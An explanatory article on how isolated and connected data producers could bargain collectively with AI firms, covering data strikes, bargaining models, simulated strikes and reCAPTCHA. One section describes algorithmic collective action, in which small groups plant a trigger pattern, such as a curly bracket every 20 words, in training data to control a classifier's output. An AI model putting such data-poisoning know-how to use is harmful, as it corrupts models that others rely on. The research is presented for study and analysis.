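# Collective action by isolated and connected data producers in bargaining with AI firms

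## Data produced alone and data produced together

AI firms, the companies that train or sell AI models, depend on records made by other people. Language models learn from forum posts, encyclopedia articles and product reviews, and image classifiers learn from labeled photographs. Most of the people who made these records had no say in how a firm would use them, and most receive nothing for it. Some economists and computer scientists have therefore proposed that these people bargain over their data collectively, as employees bargain over wages. One practical difficulty is that some of them know one another and others do not. Someone who picks out the traffic lights in a website's security check will never meet the others who did the same, while a long-serving Wikipedia editor has colleagues and probably a reputation among them.

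*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who produce data alone can stop without much trouble but find it hard to act together, while people who produce it in a community can act together but lose something personal if they stop and their friends do not. The argument takes up little more than a paragraph of the paper, but it bears directly on who could bargain with AI firms and how.

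### What counts as data labor

Li and colleagues define data labor as activities that "produce digital records useful for capital generation". The activity must create or enhance digital records, and the resulting data must help someone generate capital, for instance by improving a product or attracting advertisers. People can perform data labor whether or not they are paid for it or aware of it. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, performs paid data labor when she labels images for a computer vision company. A person who writes a post on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, performs unpaid data labor, because the post draws visitors and advertising to Reddit and AI firms train language models on it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists 24 major data deals, of which only 7 pay the people who created the data. In the other 17, including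 those over Reddit users' posts, the money goes only to intermediaries.

A data producer is anyone who performs data labor, which covers nearly everyone who uses the internet. *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (2023), a plain-language summary of the same researchers' paper, points out that even clicks on search results count, because they help the search company improve its results, attract users and sell more advertising. The two criteria exclude some activities, such as sending messages to a private mailing list, which may never generate capital for anyone. A Mechanical Turk worker who completes a behavioral experiment for a university may also not be performing data labor, although she uses the same site and collects the same kind of fee as workers who are.

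Whether an activity counts as data labor can also depend on what someone else later does with the record of it. Li's dissertation, *Democratizing Power in Tech* (2022), which contains an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of fan fiction. A story that generated no capital when its writer posted it becomes data labor once a developer scrapes it into a training set. By then, the writer can do little to withhold that story from that model. For many data producers, future contributions therefore give more bargaining power than past ones.

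Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued in 2018 that data should be treated as labor rather than as a by-product of using a service. Treating data as labor suggests that its producers could unionize, and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed "data unions" that would negotiate the terms of data use on behalf of many producers. The analogy with employment is loose, however. OpenAI trained its models on articles by journalists who work for newspapers, and Li and colleagues note that whatever protection labor law offers employees does not cover people the technology company never hired. Producers also often face two organizations, the platform (the site or service where they produce the data) and the AI firm that trains on it. Google fills both roles for Google Search, but Reddit and OpenAI are separate companies, so a Reddit user who stops posting puts pressure on Reddit first.

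### From solitary to shared work

Li and colleagues use the term "collaboration requirement" for the extent to which data producers work together, which they treat as a spectrum. At one end are tasks that people do alone, such as labeling data on Mechanical Turk, using a search engine, reviewing products on Amazon, or completing a reCAPTCHA, a test in which website visitors prove they are human and, in the process, label images. At the other end are activities that involve deliberation, communication and teamwork, such as writing posts and comments on Reddit or editing Wikipedia. Li and colleagues caution that any placement on the spectrum is approximate.

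Unlike the later paper, the dissertation also discusses who controls the work. Companies often assign the tasks people do alone, Li writes, whereas community members choose their own topics and divide the work themselves, so Reddit has little direct control over what its users post. Web searches are an exception, since nobody assigns them. Where the pattern holds, it helps a community in a dispute because its members already know how to allocate work without the company's help.

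The paper's other five dimensions are legibility (whether people know that a company is capturing their activity), end-use awareness (whether they know how the data generates capital), openness (whether the public can use the data), replaceability (how easily someone else could supply it) and livelihood overlap (whether producing it is part of how people earn a living).

The argument about collaboration and power has five premises:

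1. Isolated producers can stop without losing contact with peers or endangering a shared project.
2. They lack a shared identity, because nothing in the task brings them together, and so they rarely organize.
3. Members of a connected community can use their existing ties to organize against a company.
4. A member who withholds data while close peers carry on pays a social cost, in ties, standing or shared work.
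5. Isolated producers therefore need connections with one another, and community members need ways to withhold data or move elsewhere without losing one another.

Li and colleagues suggest that researchers and activists try to foster a sense of community among people such as Amazon reviewers. For existing communities, they suggest alternative services that let members import their history and post to the old and new services at once, along with data portability laws, which require companies to let users take their data to another service.

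The support for the other premises is uneven. To show that communities can organize, Li and colleagues cite Reddit users who coordinated a departure from the site over its changing policies. On shared identity, they cite traditional labor organizing and crowd workers, whose common professional identity helped make collective action possible. The crowd workers are an awkward example for their scheme, because those on Mechanical Turk are also one of their main examples of people who produce data in isolation. If those workers acquired a shared identity, people can form one while working alone.

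The paper bases its claim about the social loss from leaving on an imagined case, in which a Wikipedia editor objects to for-profit companies exploiting her edits and thinks about leaving, but fears losing touch with the other editors. Li's dissertation offers some survey evidence that fits this premise, though only loosely. Of 398 adult internet users in the United States surveyed in 2019, 30% said they were protesting at least one of five large technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) by stopping or changing their use of its products. Losing social connections was the most common challenge these protesters faced, but losing touch with relatives after leaving Facebook is different from losing fellow editors after leaving Wikipedia.

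Isolated producers can stop easily only as far as their relations with other people are concerned. A visitor who refuses to complete a reCAPTCHA usually does not get past it. A crowd worker who turns down a task loses the fee, and Li and colleagues themselves cite research in which crowd workers completed suspicious, privacy-violating requests because they needed the income. Product reviewers come closest to being able to refuse without losing anything. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) observe in *Data Leverage* that an Amazon customer might continue buying products and simply stop leaving ratings and reviews.

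### Joint tasks and personal ties

The spectrum combines two separate questions, whether people do the task jointly and whether they know one another. The answers usually go together, which makes a single spectrum look natural, but people can do a task jointly without knowing one another, and people who know one another can work separately.

| | The people are strangers | The people know one another |
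|---|---|---|
| **Each does the task alone** | Completing a reCAPTCHA; searching the web | Labeling images on Mechanical Turk while using a workers' forum |
| **They do the task jointly** | Fixing a typo in a Wikipedia article and moving on | Editing Wikipedia for years with the same people |

Labelers who use a forum are common. *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014) includes a survey of 59 Mechanical Turk workers about the online networks they had used to discuss the work, rate clients or find new tasks. About 60% regularly used one forum, MTurkForum, and only 13.5% used no network. The sample is small and more than a decade old, and people who take on complex engineering tasks may be unusually committed to the site, so the figures could well overstate how connected the whole workforce was. Still, they make it unlikely that workers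 had no contact with one another. Some workers in the experiment asked others how to approach particular questions, but the only answer they got was that the client might not approve.

Workers who do their tasks alone can still share a name. *Voices of Workers* (2022), a study of discussions in workers' forums, reports that the workers there often call themselves "Turkers". People who post in a forum are the most likely to feel part of a group, so we can infer little from the label about workers who never visit.

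*Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) reports that some data workers thought contact with others would help them make sense of unclear instructions, while others wanted no contact. Those who wanted none tended to regard fellow workers as foreigners who were after "easy money" and did not care about the quality of the work, and some argued that building connections was unnecessary. Sharing a task can therefore leave workers indifferent to one another or make them rivals, and introducing them may not be enough to change that.

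When the labeler who uses a forum stops working, no joint project suffers, because she was working alone. Her forum is separate from the marketplace, so she can refuse tasks for a month and still talk to everyone she knows. She does lose her pay, and if she stays away from the work for a year she may have less to talk about. But during a short refusal she can organize with others as a community can and stop work without social consequences as an isolated producer can, a combination that doesn't fit anywhere on the spectrum.

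A product reviewer with several thousand followers is in nearly the opposite position. She also writes alone, but her followers found her through her reviews and read her on the platform that hosts them, so if she stops writing she will lose their attention and some of her standing. Her following doesn't give her much capacity to organize, because most of her followers may write no reviews of their own. She could ask them to complain to the platform or shop elsewhere, but they have little of the relevant data to withhold. A passer-by who corrects a typo on Wikipedia contributes to a joint product but can stop without anybody noticing.

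These cases suggest a correction to the argument. People's ability to organize depends on their personal ties, wherever they formed them. They lose a lot socially by withholding data from a platform if they maintain those ties through it, and little if they maintain them through another channel. An isolated producer, whose task brings no contact with others who do it, may still have plenty of contact elsewhere.

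Whether the task is joint matters for a different reason. If an editor abandons an article halfway, co-editors and readers lose something even if none of them knew her. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise caution about strikes over commons data, meaning data that anyone may use, such as Wikipedia's. Such a strike would hurt readers around the world and organizations it wasn't meant to target, and they think it very likely that most strikes of this kind would do substantially more harm than good.

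### Power-to, power-over and the data levers

Li and colleagues borrow two notions of power from a review by Schneider and colleagues of what computing researchers mean by "empowerment". Power-to is an individual's ability to do something, which for a data producer means being free to stay out of an activity that generates data, or to delete the data afterwards. Power-over is a relation between actors. By the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Data producers have power-over when they can change a company's decisions about its technology. According to Li and colleagues, this happens when participation reaches a critical mass, meaning enough people for the joint effort to take effect.

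In these terms, isolated producers can exercise power-to with little social sacrifice, but they have almost no power-over. Community members have a better prospect of power-over, but each of them sacrifices more socially to exercise power-to. Sometimes neither group has much power-to. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people demand that their personal data be deleted, but once a public dataset of Reddit posts is available for download, a deletion request will not reach every copy.

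Vincent and colleagues use the term data leverage for the power that people have over an organization because its technology depends on data they contribute. A group exerts this power by taking some action with its data, or by threatening to. Vincent and colleagues describe three such actions, called data levers. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data so that the organization has less of it. In data poisoning, they contribute harmful data. In conscious data contribution, they give data to the organization's competitor to improve the competitor's product.

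People can hold a data strike without leaving a service, by using it less or by using it with software that blocks tracking. Strikes by deletion are harder to carry out, since a company can erase a person's records and keep a model already trained on them. Their success depends on whether regulators can make companies retrain or delete the models too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced one company to delete its facial recognition models along with the customer photos used to train them.

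Because striking doesn't require leaving, some community members could in principle strike without losing any social contact. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a Facebook user who stops engaging with sponsored content but continues to message her family. She can do this because the data she withholds is separate from her messages. On Reddit, the comment that an AI firm wants for training is usually also the comment that keeps a conversation going, so a user cannot easily withhold data and still take part.

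Conscious data contribution asks less of people because they can keep using the old service while giving data to a new one. Vincent and colleagues argue that social networks make data strikes harder but can help drive a move to a competitor, because one person who switches may bring friends along. Li and colleagues' premise about social cost accounts for the first effect but not the second. Someone who searches the web alone can easily switch search engines, but doing so doesn't bring others along.

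### Exit, voice and loyalty

The data levers describe what people can do with their data. The standard terms for what people can do about a relationship that has gone bad come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit is withdrawal from the relationship, as when a customer buys elsewhere. Voice is an attempt to improve it by complaining, making proposals or protesting. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to speak up. For data producers, exit means leaving the platform. A data strike by people who stay falls between exit and voice. A reviewer who quietly loses interest has withdrawn from one activity, but a thousand reviewers who stop on the same day and publish their demands are using voice.

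Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treated exit as generally free unless loyalty was present. In a later essay with the same main title, first published in 1974, he recognized that exit could be expensive even without loyalty (Hirschman 1980). A firm that has trained a supplier to make a specialized part would have to spend the time and money again to train a new supplier. A volunteer who has spent years learning a platform's tools and building a reputation there is in much the same position, whatever she feels about the other members. Some of what looks like social cost may therefore be an ordinary switching cost, and the remedies differ. Letting her import her posting history into a new service would help with the switching cost but do little for her friendships with people who stayed behind.

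Hirschman's account of voice is a harder problem for the argument because it offers a rival explanation of why isolated producers rarely organize. People who favor a policy benefit from it even if they did nothing to bring it about, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. He wrote that apparent apathy is often considerable interest combined with the expectation that someone else will act. If an AI firm agreed to pay reviewers after a strike, those who had never joined could well be paid too. Members of close communities face the same temptation, and a shared identity would not by itself remove it.

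But Hirschman also thought that the effort of using voice could become a benefit. The protests that followed the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 persuaded him that people can find taking part rewarding for its own sake, especially when they believe the public interest is at stake. This seems more likely in a forum, where members can see one another take part, than among strangers completing reCAPTCHAs.

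Voice also conveys more information than exit. Hirschman contrasted the rich detail of voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". A company can see that its customers are writing fewer reviews, but not whether they are protesting AI training, have lost interest, or can't find the review button. Isolated producers may be able to stop without straining any relationships, but the company has no demand to respond to until someone speaks for them.

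## What a refusal costs an AI firm: one person's and a group's

Even when someone speaks for data producers, an AI firm has a reason to meet their demands only if it would lose something from their refusal. In bargaining theory, each side's power depends on what both sides would lose if they made no deal. For example, a worker can hold out for higher pay more easily with three other job offers, but less easily if the employer can readily find someone else. The two sides bargain over how to divide the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal.

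When one data producer refuses, an AI firm usually loses almost nothing, because it has similar data from other people. The loss from a group's refusal depends on how many people join and whether anyone else can supply the same data. Li and colleagues' argument about isolated and connected producers concerns people's ability to refuse together. That is separate from how much a joint refusal would hurt the firm, so a well-organized group can still have little leverage.

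### Why one person's data is cheap

A shopping site that wants to know whether a customer would pay extra for faster delivery can make a good guess if it has records from thousands of people who share her age, town and buying habits. Her own records then improve the guess only slightly. The other customers have lowered the value of her data by sharing theirs. Economists call this a data externality, because the people who shared had no reason to consider the effect on her.

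*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that makes people take-it-or-leave-it offers for their data. A person accepts only if the payment covers the privacy she would lose by selling. In the simplest example, the platform has two users whose characteristics are almost perfectly correlated. User 1 cares little about privacy and sells. His data reveals nearly everything about User 2, so she has little privacy left to protect and will accept very little for her own data. Her data also reveals User 1, so he can't charge much either. The platform gets both people's data for almost nothing, even if User 2 values her privacy highly.

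Their general formula shows how quickly the price falls. Let v be the value a person puts on her privacy, and let L be the share of the platform's uncertainty about her that other people's data has already removed. In a standard case, where her own data is a somewhat noisy record of what she is like, the platform pays her

price = v × (1 − L)² / (2 − L).

If nobody else shares, L is 0 and she gets v/2. If other people's data has removed half of the uncertainty, she gets v/6, and if it has removed nine tenths, she gets about v/110. The price never rises when more people share. With two users, if the correlation between them exceeds about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both records than it would pay for one alone.

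The same formulas show what people lose by selling separately. When two users are perfectly correlated, each accepts v/6, because that covers the extra privacy she gives up once the other has sold. But once both have sold, the platform has removed two thirds of its uncertainty about each of them, a loss worth 2v/3 to each. If they could agree to sell only at a price that covered their whole loss, they would ask for at least four times as much. Acemoglu and colleagues also find a range of prices at which two outcomes are stable, one where both users sell and one where neither does, because each is willing to refuse as long as the other refuses too. The model assumes that the platform gets whichever stable outcome it prefers, which seems reasonable for strangers but less so for people who can talk to each other. In the model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make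 it worse.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a manufacturer, which uses it to set prices. The intermediary compensates each consumer only for the harm she suffers from disclosing her own data, given that everyone else has disclosed theirs. As the number of consumers increases, the payment to each one shrinks toward zero, the total paid stays below a fixed ceiling, and the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of consumers. In some cases the total payment also falls, so a large dataset costs less than a small one. In a very large market, the intermediary earns about as much per consumer as it would if the data were free.

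In Bergemann and colleagues' model, people can still charge for information that others' data doesn't predict. The model splits each consumer's willingness to pay into a part common to everyone and a part specific to her. The intermediary can learn the common part from anybody, but it can learn the specific part only from her. If people's preferences have nothing in common, the intermediary can't profit from buying their data.

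Both models concern firms that want to predict consumers' behavior, and they apply only partly to AI training. A company that trains a language model on an encyclopedia article mostly wants the article and has little interest in what it reveals about the writer. The writer's minimum price would reflect her effort or her principles, and other writers' decisions to share don't reduce either. The explanation of why people ask so little for their data therefore fits web searches and purchase histories better than encyclopedia articles. The argument about the buyer applies more easily to AI training, since another article on a well-covered subject adds little to what a firm already has.

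An individual right to opt out does not remove the externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a firm can use the data of people who validly agreed to infer things about someone who refused. The right lets an isolated producer refuse, but it gives her almost nothing to bargain with.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the writing of n people on some subject is worth 100n/(n + 10) to an AI firm. Ten people's writing is worth 50, a hundred people's about 91 and a thousand people's about 99. The curve flattens because later contributions increasingly repeat earlier ones. Researchers have found similar diminishing returns in many machine learning systems, although the shape of the curve varies by task.

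This example compares 1,000 people who review a popular phone, any of whom could replace any other, with 20 people who are the only source on how to repair a rare kind of loom. To calculate their pay, it assumes that refusing costs the producers nothing and that each negotiation splits the surplus equally. In separate bargaining, the firm expects everyone else to agree when it negotiates with each person. In joint bargaining, it gets either everyone's data or nobody's.

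| | 1,000 phone reviewers | 20 loom repairers |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of everyone's data** | 99.0 | 66.7 |
| **Loss if one person refuses** | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| **Loss if half refuse** | 1.0 | 16.7 |
| **Loss if all refuse** | 99.0 | 66.7 |
| **Pay per person, bargaining separately** | 0.0005 | 0.57 |
| **Pay per person, bargaining jointly** | 0.05 | 1.67 |

If 500 reviewers strike, the firm loses about 1% of the value of their subject, but it loses a quarter of the value of loom repair if ten loom repairers strike.

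If 100 represents $100,000, a reviewer gets about 50 cents by bargaining alone and about $50 as part of the whole group. A loom repairer gets about $570 alone and $1,670 jointly. Joint bargaining therefore multiplies the reviewers' pay by about 100 and the repairers' by only about three. The people who are easiest to do without gain the most proportionally from organizing, but they gain much less in dollars. Few reviewers would spend many evenings organizing strangers for $50.

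The reviewers also need almost everyone to join. If 900 of the 1,000 stop, the firm loses 8.1 of its 99. If 990 stop, it loses 49, because the ten who continue still provide 50. A union of half the reviewers would get about 97 cents for each member, compared with 50 cents for a reviewer bargaining alone. Nearly all of a large group's bargaining power comes from the last few people to join, who may also be the hardest to find when the producers have no contact with one another.

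The example favors the loom repairers by giving both subjects the same ceiling of 100. If the firm's customers rarely ask about looms and the ceiling for looms is 1, the firm loses only 0.17 when half of the repairers strike, less than it loses when the reviewers strike. Withholding data does much damage only if the data is both scarce and in demand. The example also treats everyone in a group as equally productive. On a real review site, a few people may write a large share of the useful reviews, and a strike that included them would hurt the firm more than the number of strikers suggests.

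Being isolated is different from being replaceable, though the phone reviewers are isolated and the loom repairers can easily be pictured as a small community. A radiologist who labels rare tumors alone at home is isolated but hard to replace. Members of a huge joke forum are connected to each other, but an AI firm could probably find equally good jokes elsewhere.

### Simulated strikes and gifts to a competitor

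Researchers began measuring the effect of data strikes before chatbots became common, using other kinds of systems. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to watch or buy. They removed some users' data, trained the system on the rest and measured how well its recommendations matched what people liked. The simulated strikers deleted their accounts but kept using the service as guests, without personalized recommendations. In other runs, users boycotted the service, deleting their data and leaving altogether. The researchers varied the size of the group and whether its members were chosen at random or had something in common, such as being women or liking documentaries.

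A moderately large strike reduced recommendation accuracy to that of the best systems of 1999. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) later gave 30–50% of users as an example of a moderate strike. Quartz calculated in *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* that 30% of Netflix's users would have been about 55 million subscribers. People rate films and choose what to watch largely on their own, so the organizers of such a strike would have to recruit tens of millions of strangers.

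In the simulations, users who did not join the strike got worse recommendations because the system had less data to learn from, and the strikers got worse ones because the system no longer had data on their tastes. A strike would affect a language model mainly in the first way, since someone who deletes her Reddit posts will get much the same answers from a chatbot as before. The simulations also assumed that the company would retrain its system without the strikers' data, which an AI firm may have no duty to do. For both reasons, a strike of the same size would probably hurt an AI firm less than it hurt the simulated company.

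Vincent and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound on the harm to a company, because they couldn't measure how many customers would abandon a service once it got worse. They also warned against withholding only some data. In earlier research by others, users who hid part of their viewing history from a recommender got recommendations that were no worse and sometimes better, so a striker who deletes only what embarrasses her may help the company.

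Strikes did more damage to small recommenders and within particular product areas. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues therefore suggest targeted strikes, which might aim to spoil recommendations for one film genre or recruit especially active users. Such a strike needs far fewer people, but the organizers have to find the right ones. Finding them should be easier in a forum for horror fans than among everyone who has rated a horror film.

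Vincent and Hecht also tested conscious data contribution, in which people give their data to a company's competitor. The worked example shows why this might achieve more than a strike. If 200 of the 1,000 reviewers stop writing, the firm's value falls by about 0.2. If the same 200 give their reviews to a new company with none, its value rises from 0 to 95. The effects differ because the curve is steep at first and flattens as a firm collects more reviews.

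The simulations had a large company with a full dataset and a small one that received data from between 1% and 50% of users. The tasks were recommending films, recommending Pinterest content, classifying images and classifying text. When 20% of users contributed, the small company got at least 80% of the way to the best achievable performance on every task. In some situations, data from 5% of users was enough to get it halfway. The datasets for the two classification tasks didn't record who produced each piece of data, so the percentages there refer to pieces of data, not people.

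Giving data to a competitor looks promising for isolated producers because it doesn't require nearly everyone to take part. But a better competitor hurts the original company only if customers switch to it, and data is no longer the only thing a competitor lacks. *The Economics of AI Training Data* notes that the most advanced models require unprecedented computing power as well as massive amounts of data. The tactic also requires data that the competitor can't already get. Anyone can download Wikipedia, so its editors have little new to offer a competitor. People's search and purchase histories are private, so isolated producers have more useful data to give.

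### When a small group is enough

A very small group may succeed if its members change their data instead of withholding it. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). Suppose a firm trains a system to predict from a résumé which occupation suits an applicant. A group of applicants agrees to insert an unusual pattern of characters into their résumés and to label themselves as software developers. They succeed if the trained system classifies any résumé with that pattern as a software developer's.

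Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the main result. If the firm's system fits its training data as well as possible, the group's success rate is at least

1 − k × (1 − α)/α,

where α is the group's share of the training data. The number k is small when the pattern is rare in other people's data. More exactly, it is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the pattern, multiplied by how strongly those résumés point to some other occupation (at most 1).

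Suppose that one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the pattern and that those résumés point as strongly as possible to other occupations, so k is 0.0001. A group that supplies one résumé in a thousand has a guaranteed success rate of about 90%. If one ordinary résumé in a hundred contains the pattern, the group needs to supply about 9% of the data for the same guarantee. The critical mass is the smallest group that reaches a chosen level of success.

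The critical mass can be so small because the system has hardly any other examples from which to learn what the group's planted pattern means. In a strike, by contrast, other people fill the gap that the strikers leave. However, the group controls only how the system treats résumés with the pattern, and the system works as well as ever for everyone else. That control is enough for applicants who want a particular classification, and they get it without bargaining. Reviewers who want a share of an AI firm's revenue would still need to show that they could do something the firm wants to avoid. Hardt and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that a small data strike would work.

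It also assumes that everyone in the group follows the plan exactly. Karan and colleagues tested what happens when some don't, using 20,000 résumés and a small language model. The plan was to insert an opening curly bracket every 20 words. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time when a group making up 0.5% of the data followed it, but less than 60% of the time when enough members used the wrong character and the wrong label. A group half that size with 10% of its members making mistakes did better than the larger group with 40% making mistakes. The smaller group had fewer correct résumés on average, about 45 compared with about 60, so the mistakes must have interfered with the plan.

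This result favors people who can talk to one another. Forum members can post instructions, answer questions and correct a newcomer who has used the wrong bracket, while someone organizing strangers may get only one chance to explain. Mistakes did less harm in larger groups, so isolated producers could in principle make up for poor coordination by recruiting more people.

The number of participants a group needs also depends on what its members can change. The résumé group could succeed with less than 1% of the data because its members controlled both the text and the label. When members could change only the text, the group needed far more participants, and the experiments for that case went up to half of the population. Product reviewers control both the words and the star rating, while someone labeling images on Mechanical Turk controls only the label.

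Several groups may also act at the same time, perhaps without knowing it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) found cases in which two groups each succeeded almost every time alone, but only about a quarter of the time when both acted at once. In a separate experiment with recommender systems, the size of a group mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were. This result is mildly encouraging for isolated producers, who may have nothing in common except the task, although similar tastes are not the same as personal ties.

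*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows when groups help or hinder one another. If several groups of equal size plant the same pattern with the same label, they have the strength of one large group. If they plant unrelated patterns, each has only its own strength, so four groups that together make up 40% of the data each have the strength of a group with 10%. If they plant the same pattern with different labels, none has any guarantee of success. In its basic form, the framework assumes that each group's members are a random sample of the population before they change their data. This assumption fits a scattered set of reviewers better than a forum whose members all write about looms, although the paper shows that the guarantees weaken only gradually as a group becomes less typical.

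Firms can also defend themselves by training with differential privacy. This method limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record. It protects people's privacy, but it also ensures that no single record matters much to the firm. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found that it weakens groups acting against a firm too, both in theory and in experiments with several datasets.

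The protection against groups is much weaker than the protection against individuals. If one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.1, a hundred records together could change it by a factor of more than 13,000. A firm can add more noise to resist larger groups, but this makes its model perform worse, so even an unsuccessful group may harm the firm.

### Whether AI firms still need this data

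All of this assumes that AI firms want more data from the public, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Firms already have copies of most of what people have posted, they can generate training data with their own models, and they can pay experts to write what they lack.

AI firms' existing copies of past work weaken a refusal mainly for communities with long histories. *The Economics of AI Training Data* reports that large models have already been trained on much of the public internet, and free collections of web pages such as Common Crawl help hold down the price of similar data. A Wikipedia editor who has contributed for 15 years can withhold only her future edits. Reviewers are less affected because their old work dates quickly. A review of a 2019 phone, for example, is of little use to someone shopping for a new one.

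Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for access to posts, many of which had been publicly visible for years. Google presumably expected to lose at least that much without the deal. Some of the money may have bought legal certainty or a steady supply of new posts, so the price is weak evidence of what the old posts alone were worth.

Synthetic data, which firms generate with their own models, threatens some isolated producers more than others. A model that can already recognize traffic lights can label new street photographs itself, so a boycott of reCAPTCHA by the people who label such pictures would probably do an AI firm little harm. Synthetic data also works well when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because the firm can keep only the correct attempts. It works less well when the firm needs new information about the world. A model can write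 a fluent review of a kettle that nobody has used, but the review contains no information about whether the kettle leaks.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* similarly describes computing power as a partial substitute for data, since it can be used to generate synthetic data, but not a full replacement for varied real-world data on unusual cases and new fields. It also says nobody has established how far the substitution can go. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the claim. The limits of synthetic data remain uncertain and may change as models improve.

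The option of hiring experts mainly weakens the bargaining position of knowledgeable volunteers. Mercor, a company that connects AI firms with specialists who produce training data, has annual revenue of about $450 million, several times what Google pays Reddit. If a forum of doctors stopped posting, a firm could hire other doctors to answer the same questions, and the cost of hiring them would limit what the volunteers could demand. In the worked example, the loom repairers' data is worth 66.7 to the firm. If the firm could hire someone to produce equivalent data for 10, a complete strike would cost it only 10, and splitting that amount equally with the firm would give the repairers 5 between them instead of 33.

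That limit is still far above zero because experts are scarce and charge by the hour. They also often work alone, which makes them isolated producers whom a firm can't easily replace. Some knowledge belongs to no profession, so a firm can hire an electrician to explain wiring but can't easily hire the one person whose dishwasher developed a particular fault.

The need for fresh data is the strongest reason to think that the public still has something to withhold. Vincent and colleagues noted in 2019 that no old data exists for some purposes, citing reviews of a new television show and location data for predicting traffic. *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists continuous feeds as a separate kind of product, which buyers pay to access over time. People who supply a feed can repeatedly threaten to stop, unlike people who sell an archive, who can bargain over it only once. Both reviewers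 and forum members produce fresh data, so the need for it does not by itself favor isolated or connected producers.

Scarcity may give an individual or a group little bargaining power if somebody else owns the scarce data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* cites an estimate that large models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and describes AI firms turning to private sources as they exhaust public ones. Much of the remaining data is in companies' databases or behind logins. Employees and customers may have produced it, but the companies control access, so they are the ones who can refuse AI firms.

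AI firms also collect fresh data from their own users. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix her dishwasher, tries the advice and reports that it didn't work has supplied information that a firm might once have needed a repair forum to get. She did this alone, probably without thinking of it as work, and the terms of service may already allow the firm to train on it. If enough people do the same, their data could replace the repair forum's even if every forum member went on strike, and the members would have no way of reaching these users to ask them to join.

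## Why CAPTCHA solvers and product reviewers rarely organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who want the same thing often fail to work together for it. Whether they do, he argued, depends mainly on how many of them there are and how much each stands to gain, and much less on whether they feel like a group. Li and colleagues instead attribute isolated producers' failure to organize to their lack of a shared identity. Two of their examples, people who solve CAPTCHAs (tests that websites use to keep out automated programs) and people who review products, show how much each explanation can account for.

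### Olson's latent groups

Olson studied benefits that go to everyone in a group once anyone obtains them, such as a tariff that protects a whole industry. Let V be the total value of the benefit to the group, F the share that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining it. That member will pay the whole cost herself only if F × V is greater than C. In a large group, F is usually tiny, so a member will rarely pay the whole cost even when V is many times C.

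In the earlier worked example, the 1,000 phone reviewers would gain about $49,000 in total, or $49 each, by bargaining jointly instead of separately. The 20 loom repairers would gain about $22,000, or $1,100 each. If organizing either group cost $1,000, one loom repairer could pay the whole amount and still come out ahead. No reviewer would pay it alone, although the reviewers as a group would get back 49 times the cost.

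The members could share the cost. In a small group, people notice when someone doesn't pay, and they can complain or stop paying too. Olson called a large group "latent" when one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other member, so nobody has a reason to react if she withholds it. He thought latent groups organized mainly through "selective incentives", which are benefits that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance, or punishments for people who don't contribute. He also thought social pressure could work in a large group if it consisted of many small branches whose members knew one another.

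Each striker also has more reason to break a data strike as it comes closer to succeeding, at least if the firm can find her and make her an offer. If 999 of the 1,000 reviewers are on strike, the only person still writing supplies reviews worth about $9,000. The firm could offer her thousands of dollars to continue, while a settlement would pay her $50.

### How reCAPTCHA turned answers into data

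CAPTCHA solvers are an extreme case of a latent group, because nearly everyone who uses the web is one. The early tests asked visitors to type distorted letters, and the answers were of no use to anyone afterwards. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn thought this was a waste of effort. In 2008, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, described a system that used the answers to transcribe old books and newspapers:

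1. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or if the word isn't in an English dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious.
2. The system distorts the suspicious word and shows it to a website visitor together with a control word, whose spelling it already knows. The two appear in random order, and the visitor must type both.
3. If she types the control word correctly, the system treats her as human and records her other answer as a guess at the suspicious word.
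4. The system shows the suspicious word to more visitors until one spelling has at least 2.5 votes. Each visitor's guess counts as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote.

Two visitors who agree with one of the text-recognition programs are enough to settle a word's transcription, and about 68% of words needed only two visitors. On 50 articles from the New York Times archive, the system got 99.1% of words right, compared with 83.5% for a text-recognition program alone. This was about as accurate as professional transcribers. In the system's first year, visitors transcribed more than 440 million words, or about 17,600 books.

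The voting that made the system accurate also made each solver dispensable. If one solver gives up, the next one gets the word. If she deliberately mistypes it, others will outvote her. The system would accept a wrong spelling only if at least two people who happened to see the same word made the same mistake, which strangers could hardly arrange.

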